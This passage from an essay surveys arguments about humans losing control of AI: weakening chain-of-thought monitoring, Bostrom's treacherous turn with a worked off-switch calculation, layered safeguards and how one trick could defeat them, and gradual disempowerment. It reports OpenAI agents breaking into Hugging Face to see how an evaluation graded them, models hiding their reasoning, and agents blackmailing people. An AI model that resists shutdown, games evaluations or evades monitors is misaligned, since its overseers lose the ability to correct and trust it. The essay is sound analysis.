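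OpenAI has mainly checked for such failures by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The company tries not to reward or penalise what the model writes there, so that training gives the model no incentive to hide anything. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company often has to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

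Pachocki still sees a strong case for training smarter models quickly, because people will need them for defence against dangerous ones. But he rejects racing ahead regardless of the risks, and he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Part of his plan is to have AI systems help with research on aligning their successors, which would meet Good's condition gradually. This works only if the first helpers are trustworthy, and OpenAI would check that partly through the monitoring he describes as weakening.

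Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, fears that people will lose control in another way. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he published his warning in November 2026, after an Anthropic employee made an unchecked claim that Claude had helped him prove the Riemann Hypothesis. According to the statement in TheWrap, Wang thinks models are already intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field, but still lack specialised know-how, experiments and "plumbing", by which he presumably means connections to the tools and data that each field uses. Once models have these, research could move faster than people can "understand or monitor".

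Wang urged people not to accept a "handover" of society to AI. Since people would do the handing over, this warning does not depend on any system seeking power. He also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable.

His chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is more optimistic. In an August essay that Giella quotes, he proposed delivering superintelligence to everyone to keep a balance of power. That would address the fear that one company or government will dominate the rest, but it would not help if the systems pursued their own aims, because everyone would then have a system they could not control.

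### Whether systems would surpass people and have other aims

Good was certain that the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion, but it would do so only if improvements did not become too hard to find, and he gave no reason to think they wouldn't. Suppose the first improvement a machine designs adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20. If each improvement instead adds as much as the last, ability grows without limit.

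The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, or even the full first premise. Pachocki writes that an AI system does not have to exceed all human capabilities to become very dangerous, only enough of them. Chess engines, for example, still have weaknesses that people don't. A discussion under *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes composed chess problems, some a couple of hundred moves deep, that people can solve while engines get lost among the possible continuations. Engines beat everyone anyway, because their opponents can rarely steer an ordinary game into such a position. People in conflict with an AI system that had similar weaknesses would have to find them and then make the outcome depend on them.

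In 2006, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised a well-known objection to the second premise. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose makers train it to value smiling human faces, and which fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces once it has the power. Hibbard complained, in a passage that *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes, that this AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

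Such a system could surely distinguish the goal it has from the one its makers meant to give it, but the difference would change its behavior only if it already aimed at what they meant. Similarly, people who learn why evolution gave them a taste for sugar do not usually start choosing food to help spread their genes.

This reply shows that a very able system could have the wrong aim, but not that it probably would. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not show that either, because it is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution does suggest that wrong aims are likely, but it is an analogy with a single case. Unlike natural selection, engineers can train models on human writing about right and wrong, test them, and retrain the ones that misbehave. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is significantly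 better aligned than its predecessor.

His account of the Hugging Face agents is more direct evidence than the comparison with evolution, because it concerns AI systems that had learned one limit and failed to respect others. It supports the first half of the premise, that training does not set a system's aims exactly, but it provides much less evidence about how often an inexact aim would put a system in serious conflict with people.

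### Why different aims could lead to the same behaviour

The third premise has the strongest argument behind it, because that argument does not rely on a comparison with human or animal drives. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task if it keeps running and no chance if its operators switch it off, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they will. If it leaves the off switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it tries to disable the switch, and the operators would catch it and shut it down half the time, its chance falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A system aiming only to complete its task would therefore leave the switch alone.

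If the system became so able that its operators would catch it only one time in ten, disabling the switch would give it a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of achieving its aim. It would now have a reason to try, although its aim had not changed. Bostrom calls such a change of behaviour a treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). If he is right, a weak system's good behaviour is little evidence of how it would behave when strong. The idea also makes the theory hard to refute, since its supporters can explain both obedience and rebellion.

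The calculation assumes that the system cares about nothing except its task. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that Bostrom's replies to critics rely on final goals being stable and overwhelming. Few people have goals like that. People pass up chances to gain power because they also value fairness, leisure or the good opinion of their friends. If training gives AI systems similarly mixed motives, a somewhat better chance of finishing one task might not be enough to make them resist their operators.

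Defenders of the premise answer that companies want systems that finish long, difficult tasks without giving up, and train them accordingly. Stuart Russell argues that even a modest goal gives a robot some reason to avoid being turned off, since it cannot fetch the coffee when it is off. The strength of that reason depends on the robot's other goals, so the third premise depends partly on the second.

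Bostrom also described situations in which an agent would change its own final goals. An agent that nobody trusts misses out on deals, so it may have reason to make keeping its promises a final goal and to let others verify the change. His theory thus allows for peaceful bargains between people and more capable systems, provided that people can verify the systems' goals.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

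An amateur who sits down to play Magnus Carlsen at chess can be almost certain of losing, but cannot say how it will happen. Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of forecast. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Magnus Carlsen has had a chess rating of 2,853, and the engine Stockfish 14 is rated 3,549 by one estimate. That 696-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.018 per game, or fewer than two points in a hundred games. The figure is rough, because engines and people earn their ratings mostly against different opponents. But we can calculate it without knowing any of the moves, and Carlsen could not foresee Stockfish's moves unless he were as strong as the engine.

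Samuel's objection that machines have no will does not weaken this forecast. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that the chess engine Stockfish only follows its programming and can still beat Magnus Carlsen.

A security team that blocks all ten of the escape plans it can think of may still miss an eleventh that an abler system finds. The team would do better with measures that do not depend on guessing the plan, such as keeping the system away from important equipment or giving it aims that escape would not serve. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that either measure would hold against a superintelligence, which is why they want nobody to build one.

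Everyone also knows what a chess engine is trying to achieve, but people might not know the final aims of a future AI system. Whatever those aims are, Bostrom expects the system to pursue the intermediate goals of preserving itself and seeking resources.

Even so, the fourth premise relies more on analogy than the others do. A chess rating summarises many games in which both sides began with equal forces. People and AI systems have no such record against each other, and people would begin by controlling the power stations, factories and armies. Extra ability also helps little in some contests. A child who has learned the right replies at noughts and crosses can draw with any opponent.

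Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI cites this as an example of overstating what intelligence can achieve by itself. Scientists had to wait for measurements, and a machine might have to wait too. Defenders can give up the webcam example and still hold that abler systems would outsmart us, because a system would not need to deduce physics from an apple to break into a computer or deceive its operator.

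They also appeal to animals and to history. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overpower its rivals as thoroughly as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. But neither comparison shows the effect of intelligence alone. The Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs, and they won with the help of steel, smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies. A lone person without tools would struggle in the gorillas' forest, and people dominate gorillas largely because they have pooled knowledge over many generations.

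AI systems might gain similar advantages, since they can share what they learn and recruit human help. Pachocki expects some agents to get people's cooperation "by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them". The comparisons therefore make defeat plausible, but they do not show how large an advantage in ability would offset a given disadvantage in resources.

### What computability theory shows

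In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) offered a proof that no program can inspect other programs in advance and always predict correctly whether running them will harm people. The proof depends on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method solves it in every case. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

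Alfonseca and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a second program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. A perfect harm-checker could therefore determine whether T stops on I, for every T and every I.
5. No method can do that, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

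Computer scientists call this a reduction of the halting problem to the harm problem, because anyone who could solve the harm problem could use the solution to solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the result with superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine, where containing it means blocking its action whenever there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise.

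The proof concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, so it does not show that any particular AI system is unpredictable or unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what that program will do. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

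Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 tiny programs written for an abstract computer with only five internal states. Experts believed these programs would run for ever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled whether each program of that size halts, even though the halting problem has no general solution.

A cautious checker could still approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, including many harmless ones. This would not meet the paper's definition of containment, but no unsafe program would get through. The theorem also does not rule out stopping a system that has already started, and it applies equally to unintelligent software that can run arbitrary programs.

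Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that billions of programs already run without a formal guarantee of safety, and that approximate checks with a small error rate may be possible. Their theorem does not justify the title of the Max Planck Society's press release about their work, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

CSER's researchers reply that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such a restricted machine could help with problems like epidemics and poverty. This disagreement is about engineering, and computability theory cannot settle it. CSER's researchers do grant that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, and this difficulty is a better reason to fear abler systems than the theorem is.

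### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, expects AI systems to become more capable than people and to seek more control. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. The mother responds because she cares about the baby and finds its crying hard to bear, even though it cannot force her to do anything. Hinton therefore proposed giving AI systems something like a maternal instinct, so that they would keep caring about people after surpassing them. He admitted that he did not know how to do this.

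Bostrom's theory gives the proposal some support. If agents tend to protect their final goals, a system that truly cared about people would try to keep that care, much as most mothers would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children. But a system that cared about people in a slightly wrong way, perhaps by valuing their safety far above their freedom, would resist correction for the same reason.

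Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke at the same conference, rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Under Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother and people to her baby, people do give up a great deal of agency. A baby can get its mother to come in the middle of the night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and whom it meets. Children take over such decisions as they grow up, but Hinton's proposal includes no stage at which people would do the same.

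## The view that people can be surpassed and stay in charge

People often have authority over those who know more than they do. A minister consults economists and then sets the budget herself, and a patient can refuse an operation that a surgeon recommends. Some writers think humanity could have a similar relationship with AI. They accept that machines surpass people at many tasks, and a few accept that machines will surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, but they deny that people must therefore lose a conflict with machines or lose their say over the future.

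Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, thinks AI is very capable but not very dangerous. Mounk writes in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that Kaplan has argued that something like artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most of what people can do, may already exist. Yet Kaplan considers AI wiping out humanity about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, and he blames science fiction for the fear. The comparison is weak because AI, unlike aliens, is something people are building. Where the fear came from doesn't matter much either. Mounk mentions a suggestion that science fiction could even add to the danger, since AI models train on those stories and may take ideas from them. Kaplan's view needs an explanation of what would keep very capable machines under control.

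### Ability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered such an account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI will change little.

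Narayanan and Kapoor think power is what matters for control, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of those tools, so they compare an AI system with people who have AI to help them. They see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent than those people.

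Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they think people would lose control only if capable systems also gained a great deal of power. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could keep power from a superintelligence, which is why alignment matters so much to them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what systems can access and do, so that less depends on the systems' aims.

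A chess grandmaster who teams up with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves, which seems to count against this view. Its proponents reply that the engine wins through speed, which few real tasks require. Where speed does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic device for the fast part and people run the rest. Proponents also think that in many other fields people already perform nearly as well as chance allows. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

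Unlike the theory of the treacherous turn, these predictions could plainly be proved wrong. But the one about persuasion may be less reassuring than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which models tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. An AI system might not need to persuade anyone to act against their interests to get access to a computer either, because it could pay for the access.

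The comparison also assumes that the AI helping people shares their goals. Engineers who use one model to check another are no safer if the checking model has goals of its own.

### How fast AI spreads

If AI spreads slowly, people have time to adapt their institutions to it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use them, and they expect the whole process to take decades. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

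Safety concerns slow change further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had relied partly on doctors who had spotted the illness first. Such failures give hospitals good reason to be cautious. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a conversation with Mounk, Narayanan still expected change to take "decades, not months or years."

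Critics think the historical comparison fails if AI can improve itself. The journalist Derek Thompson, setting out the case for superintelligence, points out that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster research would not make hospitals or law firms change any faster. They also doubt that AI can do the research yet. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 reporting that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) cannot yet do open-ended AI research, though its evidence comes from only two case studies.

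Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual effects do not imply continuity with past technologies, because AI could take decades to spread and still end up unlike anything before it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes the direction AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. The argument from slow diffusion is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they do not know what would come after the world they describe, so even if they are right, they have shown only that people could stay in charge for some decades.

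### Control without perfect alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor reject two extreme ways of controlling AI. One is to rely entirely on training to make a model behave. The other is to have a person approve everything the model does. They expect this to fail because the person would start approving actions without thinking, or a competitor with looser rules would win the business.

People who hold this view prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can test a system before its release, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves oddly. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires, so a program that books travel cannot read payroll records. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones.

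These safeguards are stronger in combination. If each of three safeguards stops nine harmful actions in ten, and they fail independently, only one action in a thousand gets past them all:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

An able opponent would look for a single trick that defeats all three safeguards, and then one action in ten might get through. Even if the safeguards were independent, a large group of agents making 100,000 attempts would succeed about a hundred times.

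The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also relies on organisations to weed out bad systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run anything important. This would catch clumsy systems, but a system that behaved well only because it was weak would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, though they accept that examining internals helps only if people invest in the methods for it.

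Companies must also want to use these controls. Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as an encouraging example. Waymo, known for its caution, leads the industry, while safety problems helped bring down the programmes at Uber and Cruise. They concede that social media turned out differently, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, and neither the market nor regulators did enough. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to give AI systems power before being sure of them.

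### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Many safety researchers treated this as a failure of alignment, while security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) took a position between the two, writing that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem.

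They also admitted that in their original essay they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They said they had paid too little attention to dangers during a model's development and testing as well. This last point limits the argument from slow diffusion, because an agent that escapes during a test can do harm before anyone has adopted it.

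Kapoor and Narayanan still think extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with ability if people make these investments.

They argue that the incidents support their view that AI develops without sudden leaps. The agents misbehaved while they were still far from causing serious harm, they were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. But people mostly hear about agents that fail to hide, so the known cases would look clumsy even if there were more skilful ones. The break-in does show that some warnings come early enough to act on. It is less certain that companies will act on them, since OpenAI had not used precautions that were already available.

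### Intelligence without a wish to rule

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), argues that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans want to dominate their rivals because they evolved by natural selection, which is a competition, but engineers don't need to build that desire into a machine.

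Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, yet he fears a takeover. Pinker gives a good reason to think machines would not enjoy power for its own sake, but this does not address Bostrom's other argument, that power is useful for almost any goal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing a wish to dominate anyone.

Pinker also doubts that a machine could get the means to take over. He says that without human cooperation it would be "an impotent brain in a vat", and he thinks people clever enough to build such a machine would not put it in charge of the world without testing it. But companies have since connected AI models to the internet and let them run programs, and the agents that escaped in July did so during a test. Pinker's claim that AI cannot reason step by step is also out of date.

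Pinker's argument about institutions has held up better. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned Pinker's class not to work on speech recognition, because he thought governments would use it only for surveillance. Rich democracies could now put a monitored camera in every bedroom, but they have not done so. Governments persecuted Enlightenment thinkers with no better technology than quills and ink. Pinker concludes that freedom depends much more on norms and laws than on machines.

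Pinker explains that norms work by regulating the behaviour of the humans who share them. An AI system might acquire these norms through training, which would be a form of alignment, or people might enforce them on it from outside, which would be a form of control. His argument therefore depends on people achieving at least one of the two.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Pinker about the drive to dominate. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs on the premise that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The company works on "world models", which learn to predict how the world will respond to an action. LeCun wants AI systems to use these models to plan towards an explicit objective, within built-in limits such as obeying humans.

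He defended this approach in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman podcast, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that engineers would first have systems as smart as a cat and could add guardrails as the systems improved. He compared this with the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades. He also said that if some systems went rogue, people could use well-behaved ones against them.

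LeCun says that language models cannot be controlled in this way, so his confidence does not extend to today's leading systems. If companies reach very capable AI through language models first, that AI will lack his guardrails. His own design would also need a reliable way to recognise what counts as obeying a human, and a system that learned this from examples might learn it slightly wrong.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who appeared on the same podcast, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run without a bug for a century or more. That standard seems too strict, since people control aircraft and power stations without such a guarantee. His better reply to the turbojet example, which Yudkowsky and Soares also make, is that people may not get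 a second attempt.

### What the word "superhuman" leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that calling machines "superhuman" concedes too much. In 2023 she asked the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio how a machine with no empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She also criticises OpenAI's charter for defining artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which she thinks reduces human intelligence to what the market will pay for. She fears that such talk leads people to value their own agency less.

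Bengio could accept all this and still warn about losing control. A chess engine has no inner life, yet it beats the best human players, and a lack of empathy might make a system more dangerous. Vallor agrees that powerful, unreliable AI systems are dangerous and need better governance.

Her argument matters more for the question of who should be in charge. People have a claim to decide even when they are not the most capable, because they have their own lives to lead and can answer for their choices. If they mattered only as problem-solvers, a better problem-solver might have a claim to replace them. Patients have a similar claim, since a surgeon needs their consent to operate even though she knows more. But their right is secure only because courts can enforce it against surgeons.

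### States and corporations

People already live with artificial agents that can do far more than any individual. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man in *Leviathan* (1651), and the political theorist David Runciman develops the idea in *The Handover* (2023). A state or corporation can own property, make promises and carry out plans, and it can outlive all its members. In 2015, for example, the British government paid off debts that went back in part to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Runciman calls the rise of modern states and corporations the first singularity, a term others use for the point at which AI outruns human control.

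On a hopeful reading of this history, people created very powerful agents and learned to restrain them with constitutions, courts and elections. The East India Company is an extreme case. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India and had an army of about 200,000 men, twice the size of Britain's. Parliament still brought the company under control, and in 1858 transferred its territories to the Crown.

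The same case supports a darker reading, that people have never fully controlled such agents. Parliament passed its first major law to regulate the company in 1773, and subduing it took 85 years from then. By 1773, a famine in Bengal had already killed a large part of the population under the company's rule. The British state, another artificial agent, was needed to subdue the company, and most Indians had no say over either. Runciman's subtitle, *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*, fits this reading, although he also credits states and corporations with much of modern prosperity.

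Both readings assume that AI systems would resemble states and corporations closely enough for the history to be a guide. Those institutions need people to carry out their plans, and people can refuse, leak documents or resign, as Coxon did. A group of AI agents might have no members who would do these things, and it could act much faster than a parliament or a court. In other ways AI should be easier to control. Engineers can copy a model, test it under thousands of conditions, and retrain it, which nobody can do with a government.

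### Where the two camps part

Koçak and colleagues tried to find out which disagreements separate the optimists from the pessimists. They had language models summarise what each guest said about the risks of AI in episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and filled in premises that a speaker had left unstated.

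This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions on that topic with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, then dropped 40 of the 9,222 pairs because both conclusions came from the same person. The models judged that the two conclusions could not both be true in 7,526 of the remaining pairs, or 82 per cent. They then looked for the premises that clashed, and set aside any clash that would disappear if the speakers resolved a more basic one.

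| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. Given how often the two sides mention each topic, they disagree about causes and forecasts much more than expected, and about facts and values less than expected. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether well-behaved systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to dangers that allow no second chance.

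Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts or of the public, and some of them spoke years before current systems existed. A guest who drew several conclusions also appears in many pairs. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later step, in which the models labelled premises as clashing. Values may also be harder to detect, because speakers left more than 40 per cent of them unstated and the models had to infer them. The study does not assess who is right.

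The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers a simpler explanation in *The Three AI Pills*, where he says that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. This fits LeCun's doubts about language models, and it partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AI will far exceed people equipped with AI. It fits Kaplan less well, because he thinks the machines may already be generally intelligent and still sees little danger.

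Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures of control to be visible and limited at first, so people can correct them. Bostrom would also expect people to catch weak and clumsy agents. Their predictions differ for agents that can hide their actions, and a long period without incidents would not show who was right.

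## The view that people give control away

People could lose their say over the future even if no AI system ever hid its actions or disobeyed an order. Those who hold this view worry that people could hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, and end up with few left to make, even though nobody would have chosen that outcome.

### Butler and Wiener on dependence

Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves because people keep the designs they find useful. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build more of them. He thought the change had already begun, since more men every day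 were spending their lives tending machines.

The letter is partly a joke, and in it Butler imagines how much people would like to see "a fertile union between two steam engines". He ends by urging readers to destroy every machine at once, and says that if they cannot, their servitude has already begun. That test is too strict, because dependence takes away people's agency only if it also stops them from changing course. People could not give up farming or sewers either without enormous loss of life, yet depending on sewers does not stop them from deciding how to live.

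Butler says in his preface to *Erewhon* that he wrote the letter before any other part of the novel. The Erewhonians have banned machinery, and a chapter called *The Book of the Machines* presents the treatise that persuaded them. The treatise argues that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice, and that people would die out within weeks if they lost all their machines and the knowledge of how to make them. A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, so a man with a spade has a longer forearm. Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent comparison of AI with people aided by AI resembles this reply.

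A century later, Norbert Wiener blamed people's character. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview published weeks before his death in 1964, he said the danger of machines getting the upper hand was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said some people worshipped gadgets, and others left decisions to machines because they were unwilling to decide for themselves. If people ended up less intelligent than their machines, he said, it would be suicide rather than assassination. He thought people used computers intelligently in only 10 per cent of cases, and that they often bought a machine to supply intelligence they lacked.

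Wiener argued in 1960 that people might be too slow to intervene. Laziness is a more hopeful explanation for losing control, because people can overcome it with effort. But a hard-working manager may also hand a decision to a machine because the machine makes it better or more cheaply. More recent versions of the argument therefore emphasize incentives more than personal failings.

### Why institutions serve people

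Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the most detailed version. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. These institutions also serve people because they cannot run without human work, thought and cooperation.
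3. As AI systems replace people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing whatever an institution rewards, including things that harm people.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others, as when a rich company buys political influence.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes.

People easily overlook the need for human work because no society has ever been able to do without it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Cafés sell coffee because people want it and have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI systems did the work, the money would go elsewhere, and businesses would cater to whoever had it.

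The economy as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving alignment for each system separately would not be enough. The early stages might also be pleasant. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining human workers more productive, and then collapse before automation is complete. People would have the least reason to object during the early stages, when they would still have the most power to do so.

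Cultures have also depended on people because an idea could survive only if people passed it on, and ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems can now spread ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Some of those models, including ones from other companies, adopted the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the example shows how a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

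Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people might be richer than today but have a smaller share of influence. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the more extreme one, people cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that ends in extinction.

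Kulveit and colleagues' prediction of extinction depends on owners losing control of their businesses, as well as on workers losing their jobs. If people still owned and directed the AI-run businesses, the profits would go to somebody who could buy food with them. That might leave most people poor and a few very rich, but humanity would not starve. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, and that some systems might in effect own themselves.

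### A state that no longer lives on wages

A simple example shows how a government could stop needing its citizens. Suppose it collects 100 billion dollars a year, of which 80 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. Its citizens demand better schools, which would cost 12 billion a year, and threaten a strike that would cut the taxes they pay by a quarter. Refusing would cost the government

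0.25 × 80 = 20 billion.

Even rulers who care only about revenue would therefore pay for the schools.

Now suppose AI systems do most of the work. The government collects 200 billion in taxes, 180 billion from AI companies and 20 billion from ordinary people. The same strike would cost it 0.25 × 20 = 5 billion, so the rulers refuse to fund the schools. They could afford the schools more easily than before, but they no longer gain by providing them. They start refusing once people's taxes fall below 12 / 0.25 = 48 billion.

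Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. But its government still taxes Norwegians heavily and needs their work, so Norway doesn't show that such institutions could survive when nobody's work is needed.

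The example also leaves out elections. A government that loses an election loses office, wherever its revenue comes from. Pensioners earn little and receive a great deal of public money, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and that a government with automated police and soldiers would find it easier to ignore an election. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building, an order that obedient machines would have carried out.

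A government could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would receive an income that the government could withhold. The danger depends on how firmly law and elections constrain the government, which is why people in stable democracies rarely worry that the state will withhold their pensions.

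### Government that citizens cannot follow

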